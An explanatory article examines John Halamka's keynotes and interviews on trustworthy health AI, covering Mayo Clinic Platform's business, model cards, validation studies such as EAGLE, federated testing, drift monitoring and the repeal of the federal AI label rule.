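# John Halamka's keynotes, podcasts and interviews on trustworthy health AI

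## Who John Halamka is and where he has spoken

John Halamka is an American emergency physician and health-technology executive. Since January 2020 he has been president of Mayo Clinic Platform, a business of Mayo Clinic, the nonprofit hospital system in Rochester, Minnesota. The Platform gives outside companies and hospitals access to de-identified patient records and helps them build, test and distribute medical AI. He also sits on the board of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US nonprofit that writes shared standards for evaluating medical AI. Since 2021 he has told hospital executives, doctors, engineers and policy specialists much the same thing, that clinicians' trust in AI has to be earned through disclosure and testing and that hospitals cannot wait long before using it.

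### Career and current posts

Halamka trained in emergency medicine and in medical informatics, the study of how clinicians record and use information. In 1998 he became chief information officer at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, and he ran its technology for about two decades. He worked there on an electronic health record that the hospital built for itself. In This Week Health's *The Credibility of AI, the Future of the EHR, and Cultural Demands* (2022), a podcast interview for hospital technology staff, he remembers the 1990s as a time when clinicians could still design software for clinicians. He also advised the George W. Bush and Obama administrations on health-record policy, and before joining Mayo he had bought clinical software and helped set national standards for it.

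He still practises medicine. In the 2022 interview he said he had about 900 patients a year and described his remote toxicology consultations on poisonous mushrooms and plants.

*John Halamka, MD, MS*, the speaker biography for a September 2026 meeting of the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO), lists him as president of Mayo Clinic Platform, a professor of emergency medicine at Mayo's medical college and a board member of CHAI. It is less clear whether he still chairs CHAI. CHAI named him chair of its first board in March 2024, and the host of *What AI Can Do — And What It Can’t* (2026), a podcast episode from the health-policy research organisation KFF, still called him a chair of the coalition in May 2026. The ASTRO biography mentions only the board seat.

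### The 140 data items

Halamka uses the HITECH Act as an example of how good intentions can cause problems for a clinic. Congress passed the act in 2009 and paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records if they could show "meaningful use" of them. Halamka chaired the Healthcare Information Technology Standards Panel, which chose technical standards for health records. He told KFF that President Obama sent him to the federal agencies to ask what each needed. The Food and Drug Administration wanted doctors to record every device in a patient's body so it could track safety and recalls. The agency that runs Medicare wanted 40 quality measures, each with a numerator and a denominator. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted data on infections and trends in violence.

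Each request was hard to refuse, but together they required a doctor or nurse to enter 140 items during an 11-minute visit, at less than five seconds an item, while listening to the patient and making no mistakes. Halamka says he helped create this workload, which he blames for clinicians' burnout.

The count is his own and he cites no source for it, so it works better as an illustration than as a measurement. On This Week Health in 2022, he gave the number as 141 and drew a moral from Don Berwick, a former head of the Medicare agency, that sometimes a system is engineered to achieve exactly the result it got.

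In the same 2022 interview, Halamka said that the market had failed to adopt electronic records and that a government push was necessary, so his story is not an argument against regulation. His complaint was about what came next. Around 2005, he and others argued for programming interfaces, which let one system request specific data from another. The industry preferred a more familiar kind of document file, then discovered that anyone could generate the files but no one could parse them. It eventually switched to interfaces. Halamka concluded that a wrong first step is sometimes the way to the right one, and that record-keeping now needed a radical revision.

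He applies the lesson to AI with another line he credits to Berwick, that automating a bad process only produces a bad result faster. His own remedy fits a little awkwardly with this. By 2026 he was telling KFF that software could listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and fill in the 140 items for the clinician to correct and sign. That would save a lot of typing but leave all 140 requirements in place, and the story gives good reason to doubt that all of them should exist. He had been more explicit about this in 2022, when he thought that even very good listening software would struggle to satisfy the existing rules and that the rules themselves would have to change.

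Halamka's years working on health records also led him to a theory of why technologies spread. In 2022, he said this happens when technology, policy and culture align. His counterexample was Google Health, a service from around 2008 that let patients store their own records. He thought it was a good product, but almost nobody used it because entering the data took too much effort for too little return. In 2026, he said the conditions for AI had come together that year.

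### What Mayo Clinic Platform sells

The business centers on letting outsiders use medical records without handing the records over, an arrangement Halamka calls "data behind glass". He told This Week Health in 2022 that Mayo had moved the records of 10 million patients to Google's cloud and removed names, addresses and phone numbers. Mayo also altered details in the doctors' notes that could identify a patient, such as job, location or family relationships. Google stores the records, but only Mayo holds the keys. Each partner gets a sealed compartment in which it can run its algorithm on the data, but it cannot take the data away or link them to other databases to identify patients.

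The business grew quickly, from about 30 partners by his count in that interview to 65 in the next one, This Week Health's *The State of Data, AI and Innovation in Healthcare* (2023). By then Mayo was also signing up other hospital systems, beginning with Mercy and its 15 million patients. These hospitals keep their own records and decide for each project whether an outside algorithm may run on them. Mayo Clinic has since said the network holds 26 petabytes of clinical information, including more than 3 billion laboratory tests and 1.6 billion clinical notes.

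Several products now rest on this base:

- For start-ups there is Accelerate. In 2023 it was a 20-week course in which young companies developed products with Mayo's data and clinicians. In September 2026, as Pennic (2026), in *Mayo Clinic Platform Accelerate Launches Multiyear Pathway for 12 Clinical AI Startups*, reported, it became a programme lasting several years.
- Drug and device companies can use Orchestrate, which Mayo Clinic describes as a single point of access to its data, AI tools and researchers.
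- Hospitals can join Insights, which supplies AI tools that Mayo has built or approved, along with advice on using them. UnityPoint Health was the first to join.
- Vendors can seek Mayo's approval and advertise it. The company Ubie did so in August 2026 for software used in patient call centres, according to Pennic (2026), in *Ubie Announces Smart Support as a Qualified Solution on Mayo Clinic Platform*.

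In November 2026 the Platform also began selling its own generative AI product. *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026) describes a chatbot, built on Mayo's medical knowledge base, that clinicians can question about diagnosis and care in more than 35 specialties. *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the chatbot works inside the electronic record, cites the medical literature in its answers and comes with 22 clinical calculators. Outside organisations can get it through the Platform's programmes for healthcare providers.

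Halamka has a stake in hospitals taking his advice. He tells them to adopt AI and to have somebody competent check it first, and he leads an organisation that sells access to the data, the checking and the means of distribution. He insists that Mayo does not sell data, which is right in the narrow sense that customers do not get a copy, but they do pay to use it. Halamka told KFF that Mayo's chief executive, Gianrico Farrugia, has asked him to "touch" the lives of 4 billion people by 2030. ASTRO's biography puts the Platform's current reach at more than 54 million, which is between 1 and 2 percent of that target if the two figures count the same thing.

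The same biography's disclosures list "none" for employment, compensation, ownership and leadership. This is odd for a man with a presidency and several board seats, so ASTRO was presumably asking about something narrower. The interest that matters here is his institutional tie to Mayo. It doesn't make his arguments wrong, but his claims about Mayo's own algorithms, which supply many of his favourite examples, need support from outside Mayo.

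### The record of appearances

The table lists Halamka's appearances from the beginning and end of the period. The details in the last column limit what anyone can safely attribute to him.

| Date | Venue and audience | Main point or announced subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | HIMSS21 Digital; health-technology professionals | AI has great promise, but obstacles to its adoption remain | Summary |
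| January 2022 | This Week Health; hospital technology leaders | AI has a credibility problem, because buyers cannot tell whom an algorithm was developed on | Full transcript, machine-made |
| January 2023 | This Week Health; hospital technology leaders | Hospitals can test each other's algorithms without pooling their data | Full transcript, machine-made |
| May 2026 | KFF's *Business of Health*; health-policy listeners | AI is "categorically different" from earlier digital technology | Full transcript, edited by staff |
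| May 2026 | New York Academy of Sciences; researchers and clinicians | How AI is changing the delivery of care | Programme listing |
| June 2026 | DHAI conference; health-AI specialists | What healthcare should and should not do next with AI | Programme listing |
| 2026 | PlatforMed, Mayo's own event; more than 260 health-system executives | AI needs trusted data and strong governance if it is to improve care | Summary with one quotation |
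| September 2026 | ASTRO annual meeting; radiation oncologists | How medical knowledge will reach people in future | Programme listing |

In 2023 he appeared on cardiologist Eric Topol's podcast and at HLTH, a large health-industry conference. In 2024 he appeared on *Gradient Dissent*, a podcast for machine-learning engineers, then at HIMSS24, on the executive interview series CXOTalk and at the Milken Institute, an economic think tank. In 2025 he spoke at the digital-health conference ViVE and to the Massachusetts Medical Society, and in October to healthsystemCIO, a publication for hospital technology chiefs.

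The long interviews are the best evidence of his views because they preserve the qualifications around a claim. Conference talks mostly survive as the few sentences that a reporter picked out. For PlatforMed, the written record is a short notice, Mayo Clinic's *From big ideas to better care* (2026), which accompanies a podcast episode recorded there. For three of the 2026 talks there is only a programme, which shows that organisers wanted him and on what subject, but not what he said. The New York Academy of Sciences' *The New Wave of AI in Healthcare 2026* billed him as a keynote speaker, DHAI gave him a 20-minute slot, and ASTRO's *Presidential Symposium*, his main engagement in the second half of the year, put him in a session on journals, online platforms and AI-written content.

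Even the full transcripts need some care. The 2023 one doesn't separate or name the speakers, and it drops decimal points, so a score of 0.3 becomes "three". KFF's staff corrected their transcript. The interviewers are also friendly. Halamka opened the KFF conversation by saying that he and the host, Chip Kahn, had worked together for 25 years, and Kahn seldom pressed him for evidence.

Halamka also reuses his anecdotes, and their details change. In 2023 he credited the maxim that technology changes while engineering principles last to Hal Abelson, who taught him at MIT. In 2026 he credited much the same idea to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who is on Mayo's board. This discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason to look for a published study behind any number he quotes from memory.

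### Four terms he relies on

Predictive AI takes information about a patient and produces a diagnosis or a risk estimate, which someone can later compare with what happened. Generative AI produces text or other content in answer to a prompt. It may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single test is weaker evidence of how well it works.

In 2022 Halamka told This Week Health that a Mayo algorithm could detect a weak heart from an Apple Watch recording with an AUC of 0.92. AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well a test separates sick patients from healthy ones. An AUC of 0.92 means there is a 92% probability that the algorithm gives a randomly chosen patient with a weak heart a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

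Positive predictive value is the share of a test's positive results that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of sick people and correctly clears 90 percent of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are sick, it gives 90 true positives and 90 false positives, a positive predictive value of 50 percent. Among 1,000 people of whom only 10 are sick, it gives 9 true positives and 99 false positives, a value of about 8 percent. The AUC can be identical in both groups, so a hospital that knows only the AUC cannot tell how many false positives its doctors will have to follow up.

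## What he says AI vendors should disclose and prove

Halamka thinks health AI has a "credibility problem", which he explains by comparing algorithms to canned soup. He told This Week Health in January 2022 that a shopper who reads on a can that a serving has 2,000 calories will probably put it back. A hospital that buys an algorithm gets no such label, so its doctors can't tell whether the developers built it with data from people like the patient in front of them. Later that year, he complained in Health Data Management's *Mayo's John Halamka on boosting confidence in AI to expand application* that people think of AI as magic "when it is in fact math".

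### From soup label to model card

Halamka proposed a label for algorithms at HIMSS21 Digital in August 2021. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic's Halamka on the 'Perfect Storm' for Innovation Around AI* (2021), he wanted it to give the race, ethnicity, gender, geography, income and education of the patients whose data went into the algorithm, along with "a statistical measure of how well it works for a given population". In 2022, he and two colleagues proposed that labels also describe an algorithm's limitations.

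By May 2026 the label had become two documents, a data card and a model card, and he told KFF that every algorithm at Mayo has both. The data card describes the patients whose data trained the algorithm, now including their physical traits, genes and environmental exposures. The model card reports how the algorithm performs in practice, broken down by race, ethnicity, zip code, age and gender. Mayo also ranks each algorithm by the harm an error could cause. These measures were for predictive AI, and he thinks generative AI needs a further safeguard because its answers vary.

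He also told KFF that he doubted patients would ever look at a data card or model card. That weakens the comparison with soup, because food labels are for the person who eats the food and these cards are for hospital buyers and clinicians.

Their accuracy depends on medical records, and Halamka sees three flaws in those. A registration clerk may enter a patient's race at three in the morning while the patient is doubled up with abdominal pain. The categories are also crude, because "Asian" covers Japanese, Chinese and Korean patients, for whom an algorithm may perform differently. And templates fill the notes with examinations that never happened, so the record of a two-minute visit shows that the doctor felt every lymph node and found them normal. He raised these as problems for training an algorithm, but they also affect the label, since a data card that gives the racial mix of the training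 patients relies on the same registration entries.

### Three algorithms and the wrong patients

In his favourite illustration, a developer builds a superb electrocardiogram (ECG) algorithm on data from a million "Scandinavian Lutherans" and a hospital in Spain then uses it. Chief Healthcare Executive's *AI Success in Healthcare Requires Transparency, Public-Private Partnership* reported this 2021 version. In the 2026 version, the Lutherans were among Mayo's Minnesota patients and the new site was rural Georgia. He told KFF that he was making the example up.

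Halamka told KFF a second story, which he presented as a real event. He said that about 20 years ago Microsoft bought a system called Amalga from its creators at MedStar, a hospital group in Washington, D.C. Microsoft staff took algorithms developed on MedStar's mostly insured patients to a clinic six blocks away, where most patients were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. He said the algorithms "didn't work at all" there, and suggested that diet or adherence to medication might have differed. He relied on memory, cited no study, and did not say what the algorithms predicted or how anyone measured the failure.

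The third algorithm belongs to Mayo and predicts illness and death from heart disease. Southwick (2025), in *Mayo Clinic's John Halamka*, quotes him as saying it works very well in patients with a body mass index below 31 and "not so good" above 35. His answer was to use it only below 31, which is sensible but leaves patients between 31 and 35 without it. He named no paper for this algorithm either. His 2021 list of things to disclose did not include body mass index, so a vendor could have filled in every demographic line of that label and still omitted the factor that mattered most for this algorithm.

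In *External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction*, Attia, Tseng and colleagues (2021) tested a Mayo algorithm that reads ECGs for signs of a weak heart pump on 4,277 adults in two Russian cities. Its AUC was 0.82, which the researchers called robust. But the algorithm produces a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it raises an alert. At the cut-off chosen on Mayo's patients, it found only 26.9 percent of the Russians with the condition, or about 7 of 26. The researchers concluded that different populations may need different cut-offs.

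### Why a label needs local figures

Only 0.6 percent of the Russian participants had a weak heart pump, compared with 7.8 percent of the Mayo patients used to develop the algorithm. When a disease is rarer, a smaller share of a test's alerts are correct, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients.

Two numbers describe the test itself. Sensitivity is the share of sick people it flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Physician's Weekly (2019) reported 86.3 and 85.7 percent for Mayo's algorithm in its original test on 52,870 patients, so call both 86 percent. Together with prevalence, the share of people who have the disease, they give the positive predictive value:

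positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 2 percent of 10,000 people have a weak heart pump, the algorithm flags 172 of those 200 people. It also flags 14 percent of the 9,800 healthy people, which makes 1,372 false alarms, so only 11 percent of its alerts are correct. If 10 percent have the condition, it gives 860 correct alerts and 1,260 false ones, so 41 percent are correct. Both rates are realistic. Mayo Clinic's *AI transforms smartwatch ECG signals into a diagnostic tool for heart failure* puts the prevalence at about 2 percent of the population and 9 percent of people over 60.

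Results from other American hospitals fit this arithmetic. Carter, Johnson and Strom (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, report a test of ECG software for the same purpose on 13,960 patients from four sites. The software had an excellent AUC of 0.92, but only 30.5 percent of its alerts were correct in this group, where 7.9 percent of patients had the condition. It was more useful for ruling the condition out, since 98.4 percent of its negative results were correct.

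A hospital therefore needs to know the cut-off and how common the disease was among the test patients, and it has to supply the prevalence among its own patients. A vendor can't print each hospital's prevalence on a label in advance, but it can offer to do the calculation.

### Explanation comes last

In 2022 Halamka's first demand was transparency about how developers had built an algorithm. His second was "testability", a way to run the algorithm on other data and see whether it works. Third was explainability, an account of why the algorithm reached a particular answer, which he said "we may not get to". Most algorithms, he said, are layered probabilistic equations that nobody can easily put into words.

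Disclosure and testing describe how an algorithm performs for groups of patients. A model card might show that an algorithm is right for nine in ten women over 60, but the doctor still can't tell whether it is right for the woman she is treating. If the algorithm gave reasons for its predictions, the doctor could check them and ignore an alert based on a laboratory value she knows is wrong. Reasons can also show that an algorithm relies on some quirk of the hospital that built it, before anyone uses it at another hospital, even one six blocks away. The cardiology review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* treats finding reasonable explanations for AI predictions as very important.

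An accurate model doesn't always have to be a black box. On about 41,000 Stanford ECGs, a deep-learning model detected weak heart pumping with an AUC of 0.94. A model using 555 standard ECG measurements reached 0.92, and one using only five reached 0.86. The simpler models also transferred better to other hospitals. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor what advantage a black-box model has over a simpler one.

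Halamka's ranking makes most sense where a quick test can check the software's answer. If software flags a possible weak heart pump, an echocardiogram (a heart ultrasound) will show whether it is right, and the doctor can manage without an explanation. The ranking is harder to defend for treatment advice, where there may be no such test and the doctor has to act on the advice or reject it.

### The trial he holds up as a model

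At HIMSS21 Halamka cited Mayo's EAGLE study as "the kind of transparency we need". EAGLE was a randomised trial of the weak-pump algorithm, published as *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021). Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, and the trial counted 50 percent or less as low.

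The researchers randomised 120 primary care teams rather than individual patients. Clinicians in one group saw the algorithm's results, and those in the other gave their usual care. When the algorithm flagged a patient, the clinician got an email suggesting an echocardiogram, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*. The trial covered 22,641 adults with no previous heart failure who had an ECG during routine care.

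Within 90 days, clinicians given the algorithm newly diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1 percent of patients, compared with 1.6 percent under usual care. Among the 6 percent of patients the algorithm flagged, the rates were 19.5 and 14.5 percent. The two groups ordered about the same number of echocardiograms overall, but clinicians who saw the algorithm's results ordered more for flagged patients. Only about half of those patients had the scan.

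Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports the gain both as a 32 percent relative increase and as five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients screened. Both are right, but the second is more useful to a clinic that wants to know what to expect.

This is good evidence because the trial tested what clinicians did with the algorithm as well as its accuracy. But the review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that EAGLE's design could not show whether patients ended up better off. Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, estimated a cost of $27,858 per year of healthy life gained, using a model that takes the benefit of early treatment from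 other trials. Mayo also paid for EAGLE and has licensed the algorithm to Anumana, a company it helped create.

EAGLE's clinics were all in Minnesota and Wisconsin, where many people have Scandinavian Lutheran roots. By Halamka's reasoning, a hospital in rural Georgia should want to see local results before relying on EAGLE's.

His summary of the trial was also wrong in places. Both at HIMSS21 and in 2022, he said it had 60,000 patients, which is more than two and a half times the real number. He also said it found an AUC of 0.92 and examined performance by race, ethnicity, age and gender. The paper's abstract has no AUC and no breakdown by race. Calculating an AUC requires knowing which patients had a weak heart, and the researchers could not have known this for the more than four in five who had no echocardiogram. He may have been thinking of a separate study of the algorithm's accuracy,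 Attia, Kapa and colleagues' *Prospective validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm*.

### "Eagle and Beagle"

In May 2026, Halamka's account changed again when he told KFF about "the Mayo Eagle and Beagle study", in which primary care clinicians used AI readings of 125,000 ECGs from consumer devices to decide whom to refer. He said patients who needed a cardiologist got their referral 30 percent faster.

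No such study exists, and he seems to have combined three. BEAGLE, published as *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (2022), screened for a different condition, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The consumer recordings come from a third study, in which Mayo patients uploaded ECGs from their Apple Watches.

| | EAGLE | BEAGLE | Apple Watch study |
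|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Weak heart pump | Atrial fibrillation | Weak heart pump |
| Patients | 22,641 | 1,003 | 2,454 |
| ECGs | Routine clinical | Routine clinical | 125,610 from watches |
| Comparison | Randomised care teams | Matched patients, not randomised | Echocardiograms, in about 420 patients |
| Main result | New diagnoses in 2.1% v 1.6% | In the high-risk group, detection in 10.6% v 3.6% | AUC of 0.88 |
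| Part of his claim it fits | Primary care; perhaps the "30%" | The name | The 125,000 recordings |

The published summaries of all three give no referral times. The most likely source of the 30 percent is EAGLE's 32 percent relative increase in diagnoses. In 2022 Halamka told Health Data Management that clinicians using the algorithm were "30 percent better at diagnosing" heart failure, which is close to the trial's result, but four years later he said "faster" instead of "better".

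The watch study collected 125,000 recordings, but Mayo Clinic reported that only 16 of the patients with an echocardiogram had a weak heart pump. The AUC of 0.88 therefore depends on how the algorithm scored those 16 people. Halamka had quoted 0.92 for the watch in January 2022, a month before the study stopped collecting recordings.

These slips support his view that buyers need the figures in writing, though they don't invalidate EAGLE's result. A hospital that relied on his spoken account would expect the algorithm to speed up referrals, which none of these studies showed.

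### The short life of the federal label

At HIMSS21, Halamka predicted that labels would come "very soon" through a collaboration of government, academia and industry. In the same talk, he recalled asking Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li whether he could download a tool to measure an algorithm's bias, the variety of its data or its fairness, and being told no each time.

A national label took more than three years to arrive. In December 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal regulator that certifies electronic record software, issued a rule called HTI-1. According to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC Finalizes Rule on Interoperability, AI Transparency* (2023), the rule was meant to give clinicians a consistent set of basic information about the algorithms they use. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Epic, Amazon and Google had opposed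 the draft. The rule had a wide reach because ONC-certified developers supported care at more than 96 percent of hospitals. Micky Tripathi, who ran ONC at the time, is now Mayo's chief AI implementation officer.

From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to show its users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered:

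- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use, intended patients and known risks
- the data it learned from
- how its developers validated it and how well it performs
- how they would maintain and monitor it

The rule was close to what Halamka had asked for, and in some ways more thorough, since it covered funding, which he had not mentioned. But it required disclosure only to the software's users, not to the public, and it set no minimum standard of accuracy.

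In December 2025, under a new administration, ONC proposed to "fully remove" the requirement, which it called the AI "model card". The law firm Reed Smith noted that the reasons were a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In February, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote to ONC that the cards work "like a nutrition label", much as Halamka would describe them.

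ONC issued the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It was much milder than the proposal, removing 14 of the agency's 60 certification criteria instead of 34 (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). It still removed the model card (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, with a few parts following on 1 January (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*), so the federal label will have lasted about two years.

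The complaint about clinical utility deserves a serious answer, because a model card only helps if someone reads it. But two years is a short time to prove that one works, and a purchasing committee can use a model card even if a busy doctor never opens it.

### What to ask a vendor

Once the repeal takes effect, a hospital that wants this information will generally have to ask for it. Halamka's demands, and the gaps in his own examples, suggest these questions:

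1. Whose records did you train this on, where did those patients live, and why were they in hospital or having the test?
2. Who entered the race, ethnicity and examination findings in those records, and how far do you trust them?
3. How well does it work for patients like mine, including by weight and age, and for whom should I not use it?
4. At the cut-off you recommend, how many alerts will I get per 1,000 of my patients, how many will be right, and how many sick patients will it miss?
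5. Who has tested it outside the hospital that built it, and did they stand to profit?
6. Has a trial shown that clinicians who use it make better decisions or that their patients do better? May I see the paper?
7. If you can't explain its answers, what quick test will tell me when it is wrong, and would a simpler model do nearly as well?
8. What harm could a wrong answer do, and how will you find out if the tool gets worse after I install it?

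## Who should test health AI, and how it should be monitored

Even if a vendor gives good answers, a hospital still has to decide whether to believe them. Halamka wants someone other than the vendor to test an AI tool before doctors use it and to keep checking it afterwards. He gives Mayo's own review as an example.

### Mayo's review

Halamka described the review to KFF in May 2026, with predictive AI in mind:

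1. Every algorithm gets a data card and a model card.
2. Mayo asks what would happen if the algorithm were wrong and places it in one of six ranks of risk. Halamka calls this step qualification.
3. Mayo approves the algorithm for use. He put the turnaround at "a week or two".

Halamka gives a low-risk and a high-risk example. An algorithm might advise his host, Chip Kahn, to eat more vegetables and walk 10,000 steps a day, and the harm from a mistake would be that Kahn eats too many vegetables. Another algorithm might inject insulin automatically, and an error could put the patient in a coma. Ranking tools by potential harm makes sense because accuracy alone doesn't determine how much care a tool needs. The insulin example seems to be hypothetical at Mayo, since Halamka couldn't think of any AI there that runs without a human nearby.

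Halamka didn't describe the ranks in between or the evidence each one requires. He gave no pass mark, such as a minimum AUC or a maximum gap between patient groups, and he didn't say who can refuse a tool or how often anyone does. Kahn asked how many of the roughly 950 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised would meet Mayo's standard. Halamka talked about which specialties adopt AI first but gave no number.

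In *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?*, a column on the Platform's website, Halamka and Cerrato write that executives lead the review and that it covered more than 100 clinical applications in a single year. Reviewers also consider staff training, privacy and how the tool fits into clinicians' work. If a tool is complex and could affect urgent or critical decisions, a qualified clinician must review its output and make the decision.

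Richard Gray, who runs Mayo's Arizona operations, gave more detail in *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic's more than 500 AI models* (Becker's Hospital Review). Many models start out as formal research projects, which the institutional review board, the same committee that checks whether Mayo's clinical trials are safe, has to review. A team under Micky Tripathi then helps decide whether the evidence is strong enough, who will own the model and how Mayo will monitor it. Department chairs and clinical leaders are also involved. The "week or two" is therefore probably the time it takes to review evidence that took much longer to gather, so a hospital that copied only the final review would miss most of the work.

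The lack of a public pass mark matters. In the same column, Halamka and Cerrato praise Stanford's evaluation of ChatEHR, a tool that summarises patients' records. They write that Stanford "only" found 0.73 hallucinations and 1.6 inaccuracies per summary, but they don't say how many would have been too many. If those categories don't overlap, summaries average more than two errors each. That might be tolerable if the errors are wrong dates for old colonoscopies, but dangerous if they are missing allergies.

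Human review can also fail. Halamka and Cerrato describe the case of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, whose hospital's AI warned that a patient was developing sepsis. Because of the alert, the charge nurse told him to give the patient intravenous fluids. Hart refused because he had seen that she had a dialysis catheter and feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a different treatment. The case does show the value of clinical experience, as Halamka and Cerrato argue, but the charge nurse was also experienced and still relied on the alert. Requiring a clinician to decide won't help much if staff feel obliged to obey the alert.

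A federal lawsuit accuses Mayo Clinic of cutting corners as it brings in AI, according to MPR News' *Federal lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic has been cutting corners* (2026). The lawsuit alone doesn't prove the claim, but published criteria would make the claim easier to judge.

### Testing without handing over the data

In 2022 Halamka told This Week Health that health AI needed a national and international framework in which "any dataset and any algorithm" could come together for testing. This is difficult because hospitals don't want to give away patients' records and vendors don't want to give away their software.

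Mayo's first answer is "data behind glass", in which partners run algorithms on its records inside a sealed cloud container. Federated testing extends the idea to other hospitals, each of which keeps its own data. The vendor's algorithm runs on the hospital's records in a secure environment, and software compares its predictions with what happened to the patients. Both get the score without the vendor seeing the records or the hospital seeing the code. Ten hospitals can produce ten sets of results this way without building a shared database.

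A project in partnership with CHAI began in May 2025. Two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse, supplied de-identified data to a company called BeeKeeper AI, which runs different vendors' heart-failure algorithms on it in a secure environment. Fierce Healthcare describes the project in *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

Tests like these are a good way to find out whether an algorithm trained in Minnesota works in Georgia. But they use old records, so they can't show what clinicians will do with the results. Mayo's EAGLE trial was valuable because it did show this. Shamim Nemati, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Reader (2024) that he would prefer government-regulated clinical trials at several sites. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that tests on old records cost less. One compromise, suggested by Halamka's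 ranks, is to require a trial for the insulin algorithm but accept tests on old records for the diet advice.

The main privacy objection is that removing names doesn't make a record anonymous. Somebody who knows a neighbour's age, home town and date of surgery might be able to pick out her record and read the rest. The danger grows when they can combine the records with another database. Halamka replies that the notes are altered and that downloading or linking records is banned.

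That is a fairly strong reply, because the sealed container blocks the easiest methods of re-identification. The protection still depends on Mayo to enforce the rules and keep intruders out. If a partner trains a model inside the container and takes the model away, it may also take traces of unusual records that the model has memorised. The reply also doesn't address the objection of a patient who simply doesn't want companies to use her records.

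### When a good algorithm gets worse

An algorithm can pass every test and then lose accuracy because patients or medical practice change, a problem called drift. Halamka gave KFF the example of an algorithm designed to work out who would benefit from remote care. It was built from data on everyone seeking such care in January 2020, and Mayo deployed it in March. By his figures, Covid then raised the share of patients using telemedicine from 3 percent to 93 percent, and the algorithm became "completely useless".

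Smaller changes are more worrying because they are easier to miss. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's health system that estimates cancer patients' chances of dying and prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life preferences. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* cites a 2022 study which found that during the pandemic the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, the study's lead author, said it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed. A routine check revealed the problem, and Parikh said many institutions don't do such checks.

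Halamka proposes post-market surveillance for health AI, similar to that for drugs. Drug makers and regulators keep collecting reports of harm after a drug goes on sale, partly because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. He wants hospitals to check whether every use of AI worked and whether it did harm, and then to keep adjusting the tool.

The comparison with drug surveillance has two weaknesses. First, a new drug generally has to pass trials before anyone can sell it, so surveillance adds to earlier evidence, whereas many AI tools reach hospitals without a trial. Second, a drug stays the same while doctors monitor it, but each adjustment to an algorithm changes the product, so old test results may no longer apply and somebody has to test it again.

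AI's effects are also hard to measure once doctors act on its advice. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that a patient will go into septic shock, and her doctor treats her in time. She never goes into shock, so her record makes the prediction look like a false alarm. Retraining the algorithm on such records could make it miss patients like her. One way to measure the tool's effect is to compare wards that use it with similar wards that don't.

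Monitoring also needs a performance limit agreed in advance and a named person who can switch the tool off. Few institutions can say what drop in performance would trigger a reassessment, and almost none have clear lines of accountability, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*.

### The cost of upkeep

This work is expensive, even for Mayo. In August, Diaz (2026) reported in *Mayo AI chief* that Mayo's chief AI officer had found maintenance costs for clinical AI "far higher" than expected. Three months earlier, Halamka had given KFF a timetable for approving tools but no budget for maintaining them.

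Another large hospital had the same trouble. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that around the start of 2025 one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which he didn't name, was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. If that meant $2 million for five models, overseeing Mayo's 500 at the same rate would cost $200 million a year. Mayo's actual cost is surely much lower, since many of its models aren't in use yet and some monitoring work can cover several models. But the estimate shows why a hospital should include upkeep in the price of a tool and install only as many tools as it can afford to monitor.

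### Small hospitals and a light-touch FDA

A small rural hospital can't afford a team like Tripathi's. Halamka doesn't expect the government to do the job for it, because the FDA under Marty Makary, its commissioner in Trump's second term, has promised "a bit of a light touch". Halamka told KFF that there would probably be little rigorous testing before sale, so vendors and hospitals would have to work out what to use. Even before this policy, in 2024, President Biden's FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, said that the agency didn't have enough staff to police AI adequately, as Reader reported.

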